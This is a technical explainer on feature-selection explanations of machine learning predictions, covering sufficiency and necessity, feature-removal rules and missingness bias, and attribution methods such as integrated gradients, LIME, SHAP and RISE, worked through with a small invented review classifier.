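# Explaining machine learning predictions by selecting input features: pixels, words, table columns, nodes, edges and subgraphs

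## What it means to explain a prediction by selecting features

A machine learning model takes an input, such as a photograph or a product review, and returns an output, usually a label with a probability. One common way to explain a single output is to identify a small part of the input that is enough, or nearly enough, for the model to give the same output again. If a classifier of medical scans still reports a haemorrhage when it receives only one bright region, a doctor can judge whether that region is a sensible basis for the report. The explanation does not show her how the network computed its output. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019) deliberately accept this limit, and their explanations identify the information a model uses without trying to summarize what the model does with it.

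### Features, scores and masks

A feature is a unit of the input that an explanation can keep or remove. In text it is a word at a particular position, so a second "excellent" further down a review is a separate feature. In an image it is a pixel or, as *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation* also allows, a superpixel, which is a patch of similar neighbouring pixels. In a table it is a column, such as a patient's age. In a graph it is a node, an edge or an attribute of a node. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features if the unit is the pixel and perhaps a few dozen if it is the superpixel, but an explanation in superpixels cannot separate two things that fall in the same patch.

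The class score, s(x), is the number the model assigns to the output being explained, usually the probability of the predicted class. An explanation selects a kept subset S of the features, and x_S is the input with every feature outside S removed. Most models can't accept an input with missing features, so a removal rule specifies what replaces them, such as a blur or a mask token. A mask represents the same selection as a list of values, one per feature, ranging from 0 for removed to 1 for kept.

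Many methods instead produce an attribution, a vector with one importance score per feature. The top-k rule turns an attribution into a subset by keeping the k features with the highest scores. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, fit 26 explanation methods into one framework and treat a selected subset as a coarse attribution in which each feature is either important or not. Either kind of explanation can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does with this input, and measuring it is a separate topic. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found that papers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity.

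A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges, such as atoms connected by bonds or people connected by friendships. A graph neural network (GNN) gives each node a list of numbers, at first just the node's attributes, and updates these lists in rounds called layers. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) breaks a layer into three steps. First, the network computes a message for each pair of connected nodes from their current lists and the relation between them. Each node then pools the messages from its neighbours, for instance by adding them up. Finally, a learned function combines the pooled message with the node's old list to give the new one. After k layers, a node's list includes information from up to k edges away, as Bahi (2026) explains in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*.

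So in an ordinary two-layer network, only the part of the graph within two edges of a node can affect the prediction for that node, and an explanation can ignore the rest. That part still contains both structure and content. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) separates where information moves in a GNN layer from what moves. An explanation can keep some of the edges (the where), some of the node attributes (the what), or some of both, as Ying and colleagues do.

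### A model small enough to check by hand

Take an invented model that scores product reviews, with s(x) as the probability that the review is positive. The model responds to three words: a = "excellent", b = "superb" and c = "cheap", which counts here as praise. The score starts at 0.1. It gains 0.6 if a or b is present, and having both adds no more than having one. It gains another 0.2 if c is present. Removing a word means deleting it. A review with all three words scores 0.9, and these are all the ways of cutting it down:

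| Subset S | Score with only S kept | Score with S removed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| {a} | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| {b} | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| {c} | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| {a, b} | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| {a, c} | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| {b, c} | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| {a, b, c} | 0.9 | 0.1 |

### The selection problem

A good explanation should keep the score high and the subset small. These aims pull against each other, and the literature trades them off in three ways, all of which Covert and colleagues write out (with a size of exactly k in the first):

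- **Budget:** maximize s(x_S) subject to |S| ≤ k.
- **Threshold:** minimize |S| subject to s(x_S) ≥ τ.
- **Penalty:** maximize s(x_S) − λ|S|.

With a budget of one word, the best choice for the review is {a} or {b}, which gives 0.7. With two words it is {a, c} or {b, c}, which gives 0.9, and adding a third word does not increase this. The smallest subsets that reach a threshold of 0.9 are the same pairs, and those that reach 0.7 are the same single words. If the threshold is 0.1 or lower, the smallest subset is empty, because the model reaches the threshold without any of the words. Carter and colleagues' method returns no subset in this case, on the grounds that a decision the model would also make for an uninformative input is a kind of default, for which no particular part of this input is responsible.

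The penalty λ applies to each word selected. The best selection is a pair of words when λ is below 0.2, a single word when λ is between 0.2 and 0.6, and no words when λ is above 0.6.

The penalty version can miss answers that the budget version finds. Suppose that in another model the best single word raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3 and the best pair raises it to 0.9. The single word beats the empty set only if λ is below 0.2, and it beats the pair only if λ is above 0.6. No λ satisfies both conditions, so the penalty version never returns the best single word, whereas the budget version returns it when the budget is one word.

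Each version requires someone to choose a number that the model does not supply. In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) think the choice of k is best left to the user. Carter and colleagues suggest setting τ according to the precision and recall that the application requires.

The answers for the review also come in pairs, since "excellent" and "superb" are interchangeable. This can happen with other models too. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a review in which "Tastes" and "good" are together sufficient for the prediction, and so are "Tastes" and "refreshing". Many methods return only one such subset, and a reader may well conclude that the word left out did not affect the prediction.

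Finding the best subset of three words is easy because there are only eight subsets to try. Each feature is either in or out, so d features have 2^d subsets. Twenty words have about a million subsets, a hundred words have about 10^30, and the number of subsets for the photograph's 50,176 pixels has more than 15,000 digits. Fixing the subset's size reduces the number, but there are still about 75 million ways to keep five words out of a hundred.

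Testing features one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination. In one of Chen and colleagues' synthetic datasets, the label depends on the product of two features, and neither feature alone carries any information about it. Ying and colleagues describe a graph version, in which an edge matters only when another path exists to complete a cycle. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) notes that finding the best subset exactly is NP-hard for general models, so nobody expects an efficient algorithm that always finds it. Working methods search greedily, let the mask take values between 0 and 1, or train a second network to predict the subset.

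### Sufficient and necessary

All three versions test S by keeping it and removing everything else. One can also test S by removing it. A subset is sufficient if keeping only that subset leaves the class score at or above the threshold τ, and necessary if removing it makes the score fall below τ.

Set τ at 0.5, where the invented model would stop calling the review positive. The pair {a, c} is sufficient with plenty to spare, since it scores 0.9 on its own, the same as the full review. Remove it, though, and the score is still 0.7, because "superb" is left and does the job that "excellent" did. The pair is enough for the prediction, and the prediction does not need it. The pair {a, b} is necessary, since deleting both words leaves 0.3. (It happens to be sufficient as well, at 0.7.)

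Whether a feature counts as necessary depends on τ, so a claim that a feature was necessary means little unless the reader knows the threshold. Raising τ to 0.9 makes {a, c} necessary too, because 0.7 is less than 0.9. It also makes "cheap" necessary by itself, even though that word alone scores only 0.3.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* avoids this by using two reference points. A subset S is sufficient if the score with only S kept is close to the full score, and necessary if the score with S removed is close to the baseline, which is the average score when no feature of the input is held fixed. Suppose the baseline for the review is 0.1. Keeping only {a, c} gives exactly the full score, but removing it leaves the score 0.6 away from the baseline. For {a, b}, both gaps are 0.2. The paper minimizes a weighted sum of the two gaps, with weight α on sufficiency and 1 − α on necessity.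 If the explanation may keep two words, {a, b} has the smallest sum for α below 2/3, and {a, c} and {b, c} tie for the smallest above it. The most important pair for the same model and review therefore depends on how much weight the user gives to sufficiency and to necessity.

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) points out that a rule from elementary logic, that if x is necessary for y then y is sufficient for x, does not carry over to causes. Necessary and sufficient subsets are still related. If a subset stays sufficient whatever else one adds to it, it must share at least one feature with every necessary subset. Otherwise one could remove the necessary subset without touching the sufficient one, and the score would still be above τ.

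*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) defines "sufficient" more strictly. The features in S must determine the prediction whatever values the other features take, not just when a removal rule has blanked them out. "Excellent" meets this definition at τ = 0.5 because the other two words can only add to the score. Strict sufficiency is much harder to establish for a real network.

### Explaining a model, or building one that selects

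So far the model has been finished before anyone explains it. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) calls such a model frozen, meaning that the explainer may query it but may not change it. An explanation can therefore be wrong about the model. For example, the table shows that "cheap" alone was not enough for the positive verdict, so anyone who reports that it was is mistaken.

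The alternative is to build selection into the model. One component, the selector, picks features, and a second component makes the prediction from those features alone. *From Pixels to Perception* (2025) does this, arguing that such explanations capture the model's behaviour by design. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, also consider this approach more faithful, but their experiments show that it can reduce accuracy. On the SST sentiment dataset, an ordinary classifier was 86.16% accurate, while two models with built-in word selection were 81.99% and 84.13% accurate. On a news-topic dataset, the difference nearly disappeared.

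"By design" is also a bit too strong. The predictor receives only the chosen words, but the selector receives the whole review, and its choice can encode the answer. For example, it could keep a comma whenever the review is positive and a full stop whenever it is negative, and the predictor would then be very accurate using punctuation alone.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) defines per-input selection as finding a minimal subset of features that leaves the distribution of the label unchanged, and notes that this distribution can come from either the data or a trained model. Suppose that real reviewers mostly write "cheap" as a complaint. If we select features using the distribution from the data, we learn about reviewers, but if we use the one from the invented model, we learn about the model, including that it mistakenly adds 0.2 for the word.

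### From one subset for all inputs to one for each

Statisticians were selecting features well before anyone wanted to explain a neural network. They wanted compact models, so they looked for one subset of variables to use for every input and discarded the rest. Treviso and Martins trace the modern methods back to a typology that Guyon and Elisseeff drew up in 2003. Wrapper methods train a model on each candidate subset and compare the results. The similar methods used today delete words from one input and query the model again. Filter methods rank variables by some measure of importance and keep the top ones, much as one now thresholds an attribution. Embedded methods select variables during training, typically with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful variables to exactly zero. Models with a built-in selector developed from these methods.

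The mathematics is nearly the same whether features are selected for one input or for a whole dataset. Covert and colleagues observe that replacing the score on one input with performance over the whole dataset turns the problems above into conventional feature selection. Conversely, Carter and colleagues take backward selection, a standard statistical procedure that discards variables one by one, and apply it to each input separately.

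But a subset chosen for a whole dataset doesn't show which features mattered in a given example. Cancela, Bolón-Canedo and colleagues (2019) aimed to fix this in *A scalable saliency-based Feature selection method with instance level information*. Chen and colleagues, who named the per-input version "instancewise feature selection", built a dataset to show the difference. In each input, the first feature determines whether the label depends on features 2 to 5 or on features 6 to 9. A single subset for all inputs has to include all nine features, although the label of any one input depends on at most five.

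## How a feature is removed from an input

Words can be deleted from the input to the invented review model because what remains is still a review. But a network for photographs needs a value for every pixel, and a credit model with twelve columns needs twelve values. Removing a feature from these models therefore means replacing its value with another, and the model's output depends on the replacement as well as on the features that remain.

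Covert and colleagues require a removal rule to meet two conditions. When every feature is kept, the score must equal the model's ordinary output. The score of x_S must also depend only on the kept features, so two inputs that agree on S get the same score. Under some common rules, the removed values still affect the score.

### Pixels, words and columns

The simplest rule for images sets the removed pixels to zero, which usually makes them black. The intuition is that a zero adds nothing in a simple model. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, object that black is still an arbitrary choice if it covers only part of the image, or if the network adds constants of its own. Black pixels can also be evidence for a prediction, as in an X-ray. Other rules replace the removed pixels with grey, the average colour of the dataset, random noise, or colours extended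 from neighbouring pixels.

Blurring avoids hard-edged patches but leaves some information behind. Covert and colleagues note that a mountain is still recognizable after blurring, and Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognize the contents of photographs blurred across the whole image. A generative model can instead fill the removed region with plausible content. This looks the most natural, but if a dog's head is removed, a good generator will probably fill in another dog's head.

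A word can be removed by deleting it, replacing it with a mask token (a placeholder that some language models learn during training), or zeroing its embedding, which is the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) uses a zero vector for every word that isn't selected. Deleting a word moves all the later words to new positions and can leave a fluent sentence with a different meaning, as when "not cheap" becomes "cheap". A mask token keeps the positions, but a model that wasn't trained with mask tokens has no learned response to them.

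To remove a feature from a table input, one can replace its value with a fixed one, such as the column's mean, or average the score over many sampled values, drawn for example from a uniform distribution or from the column's values in the data. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the scores of many altered inputs, samples a categorical column from the values the input did not have. For a yes/no column, this is always the opposite answer, so the score after the replacement still depends on the original answer.

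Researchers can also train models to handle missing features. They can fit a separate model to every subset of features, which is impractical beyond a few features, or put zeros into the training data so that the model learns to treat zero as "missing". They can also train a surrogate, a second model that learns to match the original's outputs from partial inputs. These methods give more sensible scores, but the scores usually come from a model other than the one that needs explaining.

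### Nodes and edges

Graph neural networks accept graphs of any size, so nodes and edges can actually be deleted from the input. Deleting a node also deletes its edges. Setting a node's attributes to zero removes less information, because in later layers the node can still pass on what it receives from its neighbours. An edge can also have a mask value between 0 and 1, which multiplies the message sent along it.

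In networks with degree normalization, which scale messages by the number of edges a node has, deleting one edge also rescales the messages from the others. Suppose a node averages four messages, 0, 4, 4 and 4, and gets 3. If we delete the edge that carries the 0, the average rises to 4, even though that edge added nothing to the sum. If we instead multiply its message by 0 and leave the degree at four, the average stays at 3. Both procedures count as "removing the edge", so the edge's measured importance depends on which one we use.

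Graph convolutional networks typically divide each message by the square root of the product of the degrees of the two nodes the edge connects. If the code recomputes the degrees after an edge is deleted, the messages on every other edge at either node are rescaled. When a node's degree falls from 4 to 3, for example, each of its remaining messages gains about 15% in weight. A drop in the class score may come from this rescaling, so a paper that reports results from deleting edges should state whether its code recomputes the degrees.

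### Marginal or conditional

Researchers have disagreed about whether sampled replacements should fit the features we keep. Marginal removal draws the missing values from their distribution in the whole dataset, while conditional removal draws them only from cases that match the kept features.

Suppose a table has two columns, which are both 1 in half the rows and both 0 in the rest. A model outputs the first column and ignores the second. The input is (1, 1).

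| Columns kept | Score, marginal removal | Score, conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| first | 1 | 1 |
| second | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

If we keep only the second column, marginal removal sets the first column to 1 half the time, so the average score is 0.5. Conditional removal uses only rows where the second column is 1. The first column is 1 in all of them, so the score is 1. At a threshold of 0.9, conditional removal therefore makes the second column a sufficient explanation, even though the model never uses it.

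Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this example against conditional removal. They compute Shapley values, which average how much restoring a feature adds to the score over all possible orders of restoring the features. The ignored column gets 0 under marginal removal and 0.25 under conditional removal. They argue that columns may be correlated in the world for many reasons, but inside the computer the inputs affect only the output, not each other. Setting one input by hand therefore leaves the joint distribution of the others unchanged, and averaging over that distribution is exactly marginal removal. Lundberg and Lee, who created SHAP, a widely used package for Shapley values, justified it with conditional removal and then used marginal removal as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues reject that justification and consider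 marginal removal the correct method. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) also rejects conditional removal for correlated features, because it turns correlations into causal effects that don't exist.

The problem with marginal removal is that it runs the model on (0, 1), a row that never occurs. Another model, which multiplies the two columns, agrees with the original on every real row. If we keep only the first column, marginal removal gives 1 for the model that copies it and 0.5 for the model that multiplies, while conditional removal gives 1 for both. The marginal result reflects a real difference between the two models, but that difference never affects their output on a real input. Covert and colleagues argue more formally that conditional removal is the only rule consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

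Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice between marginal and conditional removal depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality without using body mass index. Marginal removal gave body mass index no importance, whereas conditional removal gave it some because it correlates with features the model uses. The conditional result is misleading about the model's formula, but conditional removal could also expose a model that relies indirectly on a sensitive attribute its developers excluded.

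Chen, Janizek and colleagues also compared marginal and conditional removal on loan applications, resetting each applicant's highest-ranked features to their averages, one at a time. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. This was close to guaranteed, since in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly how much the output falls when that feature is reset to its average. They also used real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a sparse model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional removal spread the credit across the group and recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal removal did.

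*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) makes a similar distinction, using marginal removal to explain a model and conditional removal to explain the wider system it belongs to. It adds a third option that samples according to causal relations between the real features, so that setting a person's education would also shift their likely income. The paper calls this option "interventional", the word Chen, Janizek and colleagues use for marginal removal. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial. If the aim is faithfulness to the model, marginal removal seems to me the better fit, although some of its scores will describe inputs the model will never receive.

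### Three choices behind every method

In Covert and colleagues' framework, the removal rule is one of three choices that together specify an explanation method. Someone also has to choose which output to watch as features come and go, and how to summarize the effects. These are the choices behind seven of the 26 methods they cover:

| Method | Removal rule | Output watched | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
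| Occlusion | zeros | class score | effect of removing each feature alone |
| RISE | zeros | class score | average score when the feature is kept |
| KernelSHAP | marginal sampling | class score | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | marginal sampling | loss over the dataset | effect of removing each feature alone |
| Extremal Perturbations | blur | class score | best subset of fixed size |
| FIDO-CA | generative model | class score | best subset, with a penalty on size |
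| Learning to Explain | surrogate model | difference from the full output | best subset of fixed size |

Occlusion and RISE differ only in how they summarize. The choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues created more than 60 new methods by recombining them.

The choice of which output to measure can reverse the conclusion about a feature. Suppose the invented review was really negative, because its author meant "cheap" as a complaint. Adding "cheap" to the other two words raises the class score from 0.7 to 0.9, so the word supports the model's prediction. But it also raises the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label, from 1.20 to 2.30, so the word makes the prediction worse. How the changes are summarized matters just as much. Removing words one at a time gives "excellent" an importance of zero, because the score stays the same as long as "superb"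 remains. Adding words one at a time to an empty review gives "excellent" an importance of 0.6.

### When the replacement moves the prediction

Rows such as (0, 1) and photographs with black squares are unlike anything in the training data. This mismatch is called distribution shift. Training constrains a model's output only on inputs similar to the training data, and elsewhere the output can be close to arbitrary. If the score falls after we black out a dog's head, we don't know whether the missing head or the added black square caused the drop. Jain and colleagues call it missingness bias when replacements push predictions in a systematic direction.

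Their 2022 experiments used 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image dataset, and a ResNet-50, a convolutional network. They blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels. As they blacked out more squares, the network increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, presumably because the black squares made the photographs look a bit like crosswords. Predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least salient squares first. With a quarter of the image removed, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the picture. Filling the squares with average or random colours worked about as badly. Blurring reduced the bias but also removed less information.

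They compared this with a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them as a set of tokens. The set can have any size, so one can drop tokens without replacing them. When tokens were dropped, the transformer mostly kept its original prediction or switched to a related class. Dropping tokens doesn't fully explain this result, because the transformer was also much less biased than the ResNet when the researchers blacked out pixels instead.

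The bias also affected explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight different replacement colours, and the top features for different colours agreed little more than random selections would. Retraining the ResNet on images with half the patches blacked out made its predictions much more stable. But retraining produces a new model, whose explanations may not hold for the old one. The removal rule can also change which explanation method performs best in a comparison.

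### Correcting the output instead of the model

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a remedy that needs much less computation and leaves the original model unchanged. In their opening example, a vision transformer that detects brain tumours changed its answer from "tumour" to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of a scan, even though the tumour was still visible. Replacing pixels can therefore mislead transformers too.

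One measure of missingness bias compares how often the model predicts each class before and after features are removed. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q log(q/p), where p is a class's frequency on complete inputs and q its frequency on inputs with features removed. If a model predicts a tumour in half of the complete scans but in only a tenth of the masked ones, the divergence is 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37. A divergence of zero means that the overall class frequencies did not change, though individual predictions may have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

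The correction replaces the logits z, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities, with Wz + b. The matrix W and the vector b are fitted so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the model's prediction for the complete input. With four classes, this means fitting only 20 numbers. The fitting problem is convex, so ordinary optimization can't get stuck in a poor local solution, and the training runs that Sridhar and colleagues timed took at most five seconds. They recommend a separate correction for each removal rate because the bias depends strongly on how much of the input is missing.

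They tested it on eight medical datasets, with a vision transformer for images, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for text and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, for tables. The correction often left less bias than retraining or changing the architecture, without reducing accuracy. Retraining did better on the brain scans, where it left a divergence of only 0.00067. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because it used a set of corrections, while retraining used one model. A single correction for all removal rates usually did worse than retraining.

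Using XGBoost's built-in support for missing values made the bias worse on two of the three tabular datasets. Even after retraining, the language model had divergences of 0.15 and 0.17, more than five times the highest value for any retrained image or table model.

LIME and SHAP also gave better explanations of the corrected model on the brain scans, as measured by how little the model's confidence fell when only the top-ranked patches were kept. I would discount this result because the correction trains the model to keep its prediction the same when patches are missing, so confidence would probably fall less for almost any ranking. The training target also brings the method closer to conditional removal, since the corrected score estimates what the model would have predicted from the complete input. An explanation built on that score therefore describes both the data and the original model.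 The method needs access to the logits, which some commercial language models don't provide, and it can overfit when there are a great many classes, such as the words in a language model's vocabulary.

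## Scoring every feature and keeping the highest

A common way to choose which features to keep is to score each one with an attribution method and keep the k highest. This avoids searching through subsets, and sorting the scores takes milliseconds even for 50,176 pixels. But each feature gets one fixed score, while its usefulness may depend on which other features the explanation keeps.

Gradient-based attribution methods need access to the network's internals. LIME, Kernel SHAP and RISE only send inputs to the model and read the class score, so they work on almost any model, but they usually need thousands of model evaluations per explanation.

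### Gradients

The gradient ∂s/∂x_i is the rate at which the class score s changes as feature i changes. A forward pass through the network computes the score, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every feature. Some researchers rank features by the absolute value of the gradient, so features that lower the score can also rank near the top. Others multiply the gradient by the feature's value. In a linear model, that product is the feature's exact contribution to the output.

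In other models, the gradient measures only how the score changes very close to the input, where the score may be flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the function's only input.

The same thing happens with the invented review. To compute gradients, we have to let words be partly present, so let a, b and c be mask values from 0 to 1, and let the score be 0.1 + 0.6(a + b − ab) + 0.2c. This agrees with the original model when all values are 0 or 1. The gradient for a is 0.6(1 − b), which is zero in the full review because b is 1. "Superb" gets zero for the same reason, and "cheap" gets 0.2. If the explanation can keep only one word, the gradient selects "cheap", which scores only 0.3 on its own.

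### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues get around flat regions by averaging the gradient over a path. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′ that represents the absence of features, such as a black image or a text whose embeddings are all zero. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages each feature's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in that feature:

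IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂s(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt

The scores add up to s(x) − s(x′), a property called completeness. At each small step along the path, the class score changes by the sum, over all features, of the gradient times the change in the feature. Adding up the steps gives the total change in the class score.

For the review, a, b and c all equal t along the path from no words to all three words. The gradient for a is 0.6(1 − t), which averages 0.3 as t goes from 0 to 1. "Superb" also gets 0.3 and "cheap" gets 0.2. The total is 0.8, which equals the score with all three words (0.9) minus the score with none (0.1).

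The software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calls were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. By completeness, the scores should add up to the change in the class score, so a user can compare the two and add more points if they differ.

The method proved useful for debugging a network that predicts the activity of molecules. Several atoms received identical scores even though they had different neighbours. The researchers found that the architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so it treated atoms identically if they had the same type and the same number and kinds of bonds.

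The scores depend heavily on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with a model that multiplies two numbers, at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), each number gets 1/2. From the baseline (1, 0), the first number gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second one changes. A feature that already equals its baseline value always gets zero, so with a black baseline, a black pixel gets no credit even if the model responds to it.

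### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, whose linear model only has to match the original model near one input. For text and images, it works as follows:

1. Remove random selections of words or superpixels from the input to make N altered versions, and record the model's score for each.
2. Give each version the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
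3. Choose K features with Lasso, a linear regression whose penalty sets many weights to zero.
4. Fit a linear model to those K features by weighted least squares, without the penalty. Its weights are the scores.

LIME needs no access to the model's internals. With 5,000 altered versions of the input, it explained one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. It took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception image network.

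The value of σ can change the ranking. Suppose LIME uses all eight versions of the review and weights them equally. "Excellent" adds 0.6 in versions without "superb" and nothing in versions with it, so its score is 0.3. "Superb" also gets 0.3, and "cheap" gets 0.2. Now suppose each missing word divides a version's weight by three. Versions with "superb" then have three quarters of the total weight, so "excellent" scores a quarter of 0.6, or 0.15. "Superb" also falls to 0.15, and "cheap", still at 0.2, ranks first.

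Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose true features they knew. They used two datasets of 2,000 product reviews each, one for books and one for DVDs, and trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees. These models used at most ten words for any review, and each explanation could list ten words. They measured recall, the share of the words the model used that appeared in the explanation. LIME's average recall was above 90% for both kinds of model on both datasets.

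"Why Should I Trust You?" compared LIME with a greedy procedure that removed the most influential word at each step until the prediction changed. The greedy procedure had much lower recall than LIME on decision trees, because changing a single word often didn't change a tree's prediction. A method that took gradients of a smooth approximation to the whole model also had low recall.

This was good early evidence that LIME could find the words a simple model used. But when the model used ten or fewer words, a ten-word explanation had room for all of them, so LIME did not have to choose between them. Recall also doesn't measure whether the chosen words are sufficient together. In the invented model, {a, b} and {a, c} each include two of the three words the model uses, so they have the same recall, but {a, b} scores 0.7 and {a, c} scores 0.9.

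Another experiment tested whether people could use the explanations to recognize a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing any explanations, ten trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After seeing LIME's superpixels, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Because a single cue drove these predictions, the experiment did not test whether the explanations could separate redundant features.

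### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. In an explanation, the features are the members and the class score is what they earn. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ |S|!(d − |S| − 1)!/d! × [s(x_{S∪{i}}) − s(x_S)]

where the sum runs over every subset S that doesn't contain i. The bracket is what feature i adds to S, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order.

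The review's three words have six possible orders. "Excellent" comes before "superb" in three of them and adds 0.6. In the other three it adds nothing, so its Shapley value, the average over all six, is 0.3. "Superb" also gets 0.3 by the same reasoning, and "cheap" gets 0.2 because it adds 0.2 in every order. Integrated gradients gave the same scores, but the two methods can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller number along the whole path, while Shapley values split the credit equally between x₁ and x₂.

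Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argue for Shapley values from three properties. The feature scores plus the baseline score should equal the model's output. A feature absent from the input should get a score of zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score should not fall. Once the removal rule is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive scores with all three properties.

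Computing the values exactly for d features takes 2^d evaluations, which is generally infeasible when d is more than about 20. One alternative is to sample random orders of the features. Each order takes about d evaluations and gives one estimate for every feature.

Kernel SHAP usually reaches the same accuracy with fewer evaluations. It runs a linear regression on masked inputs, as LIME does, but gives a subset of size m the weight

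(d − 1) / [C(d, m) × m × (d − m)]

where C(d, m) is the number of subsets of that size. With ten features, a subset of one has a weight of 0.1, as does a subset of nine, while a subset of five has a weight of only about 0.0014. LIME puts the most weight on versions close to the full input, but Kernel SHAP puts as much on nearly empty ones. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full subsets, so the regression must match those two scores exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that this regression returns the exact Shapley values if it includes every subset. With a sample of subsets it returns an approximation.

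The number of evaluations also depends on the removal rule. With marginal removal, 2,000 masks and 100 replacement rows per mask require 200,000 evaluations. In one experiment on handwritten digits, Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples. TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly and without sampling for models made of decision trees, but it requires access to the trees. Some graph methods apply Shapley values to whole subgraphs.

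### RISE

RISE scores pixels by averaging the model's output over random masks. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, begin with a grid of 7 by 7 cells and keep each cell with probability 1/2. They enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the image, shift it by a random amount, and multiply the image by it, which darkens the removed areas. The score of pixel i over N masks is

R_i = Σ s(x ⊙ m) × m_i / (N × E[m_i])

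where m is a mask, x ⊙ m is the darkened image, and E[m_i] is the average mask value at pixel i. If every mask value were 0 or 1, this would estimate the average class score when pixel i is kept.

The coarse grid has only 2^49 possible masks, compared with 2^50,176 for separate pixels, so a sample covers more of them. It also avoids the fine random noise that can cause large changes in a network's output. But each cell is 32 pixels wide, so the map can't show much fine detail. RISE needs only the model's output. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another, but some of the maps still had background noise, partly because the sample of masks was limited.

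For the review, RISE keeps each word with probability 1/2 and gives "excellent" and "superb" a score of 0.80 and "cheap" 0.75. A word with no effect on the model would get 0.65, because the other words still raise the average. So RISE scores are useful for ranking features but don't measure how much each feature contributes.

### What the methods share and what to report

Sarpong and Commey show that LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients describe the prediction with the same formula, g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φ_i z_i, where z_i is 1 if feature i is kept and 0 if it is removed, and φ₀ is the score with no features kept. The methods differ only in how they calculate each φ_i.

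| Method | Access needed | Model evaluations | Scores for "excellent", "superb", "cheap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | gradients | one forward and one backward pass | 0, 0, 0.2 |
| Integrated gradients | gradients | usually 20 to 300 gradient calls | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 |
| LIME, equal weights | output only | one per altered version, often thousands | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 |
| LIME, weight cut to a third per missing word | output only | one per altered version, often thousands | 0.15, 0.15, 0.2 |
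| Exact Shapley values | output only | 2^d, times any replacement samples | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Kernel SHAP | output only | one per mask, times any replacement samples | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 with all subsets |
| RISE | output only | 4,000 to 8,000 in the original tests | 0.80, 0.80, 0.75 |

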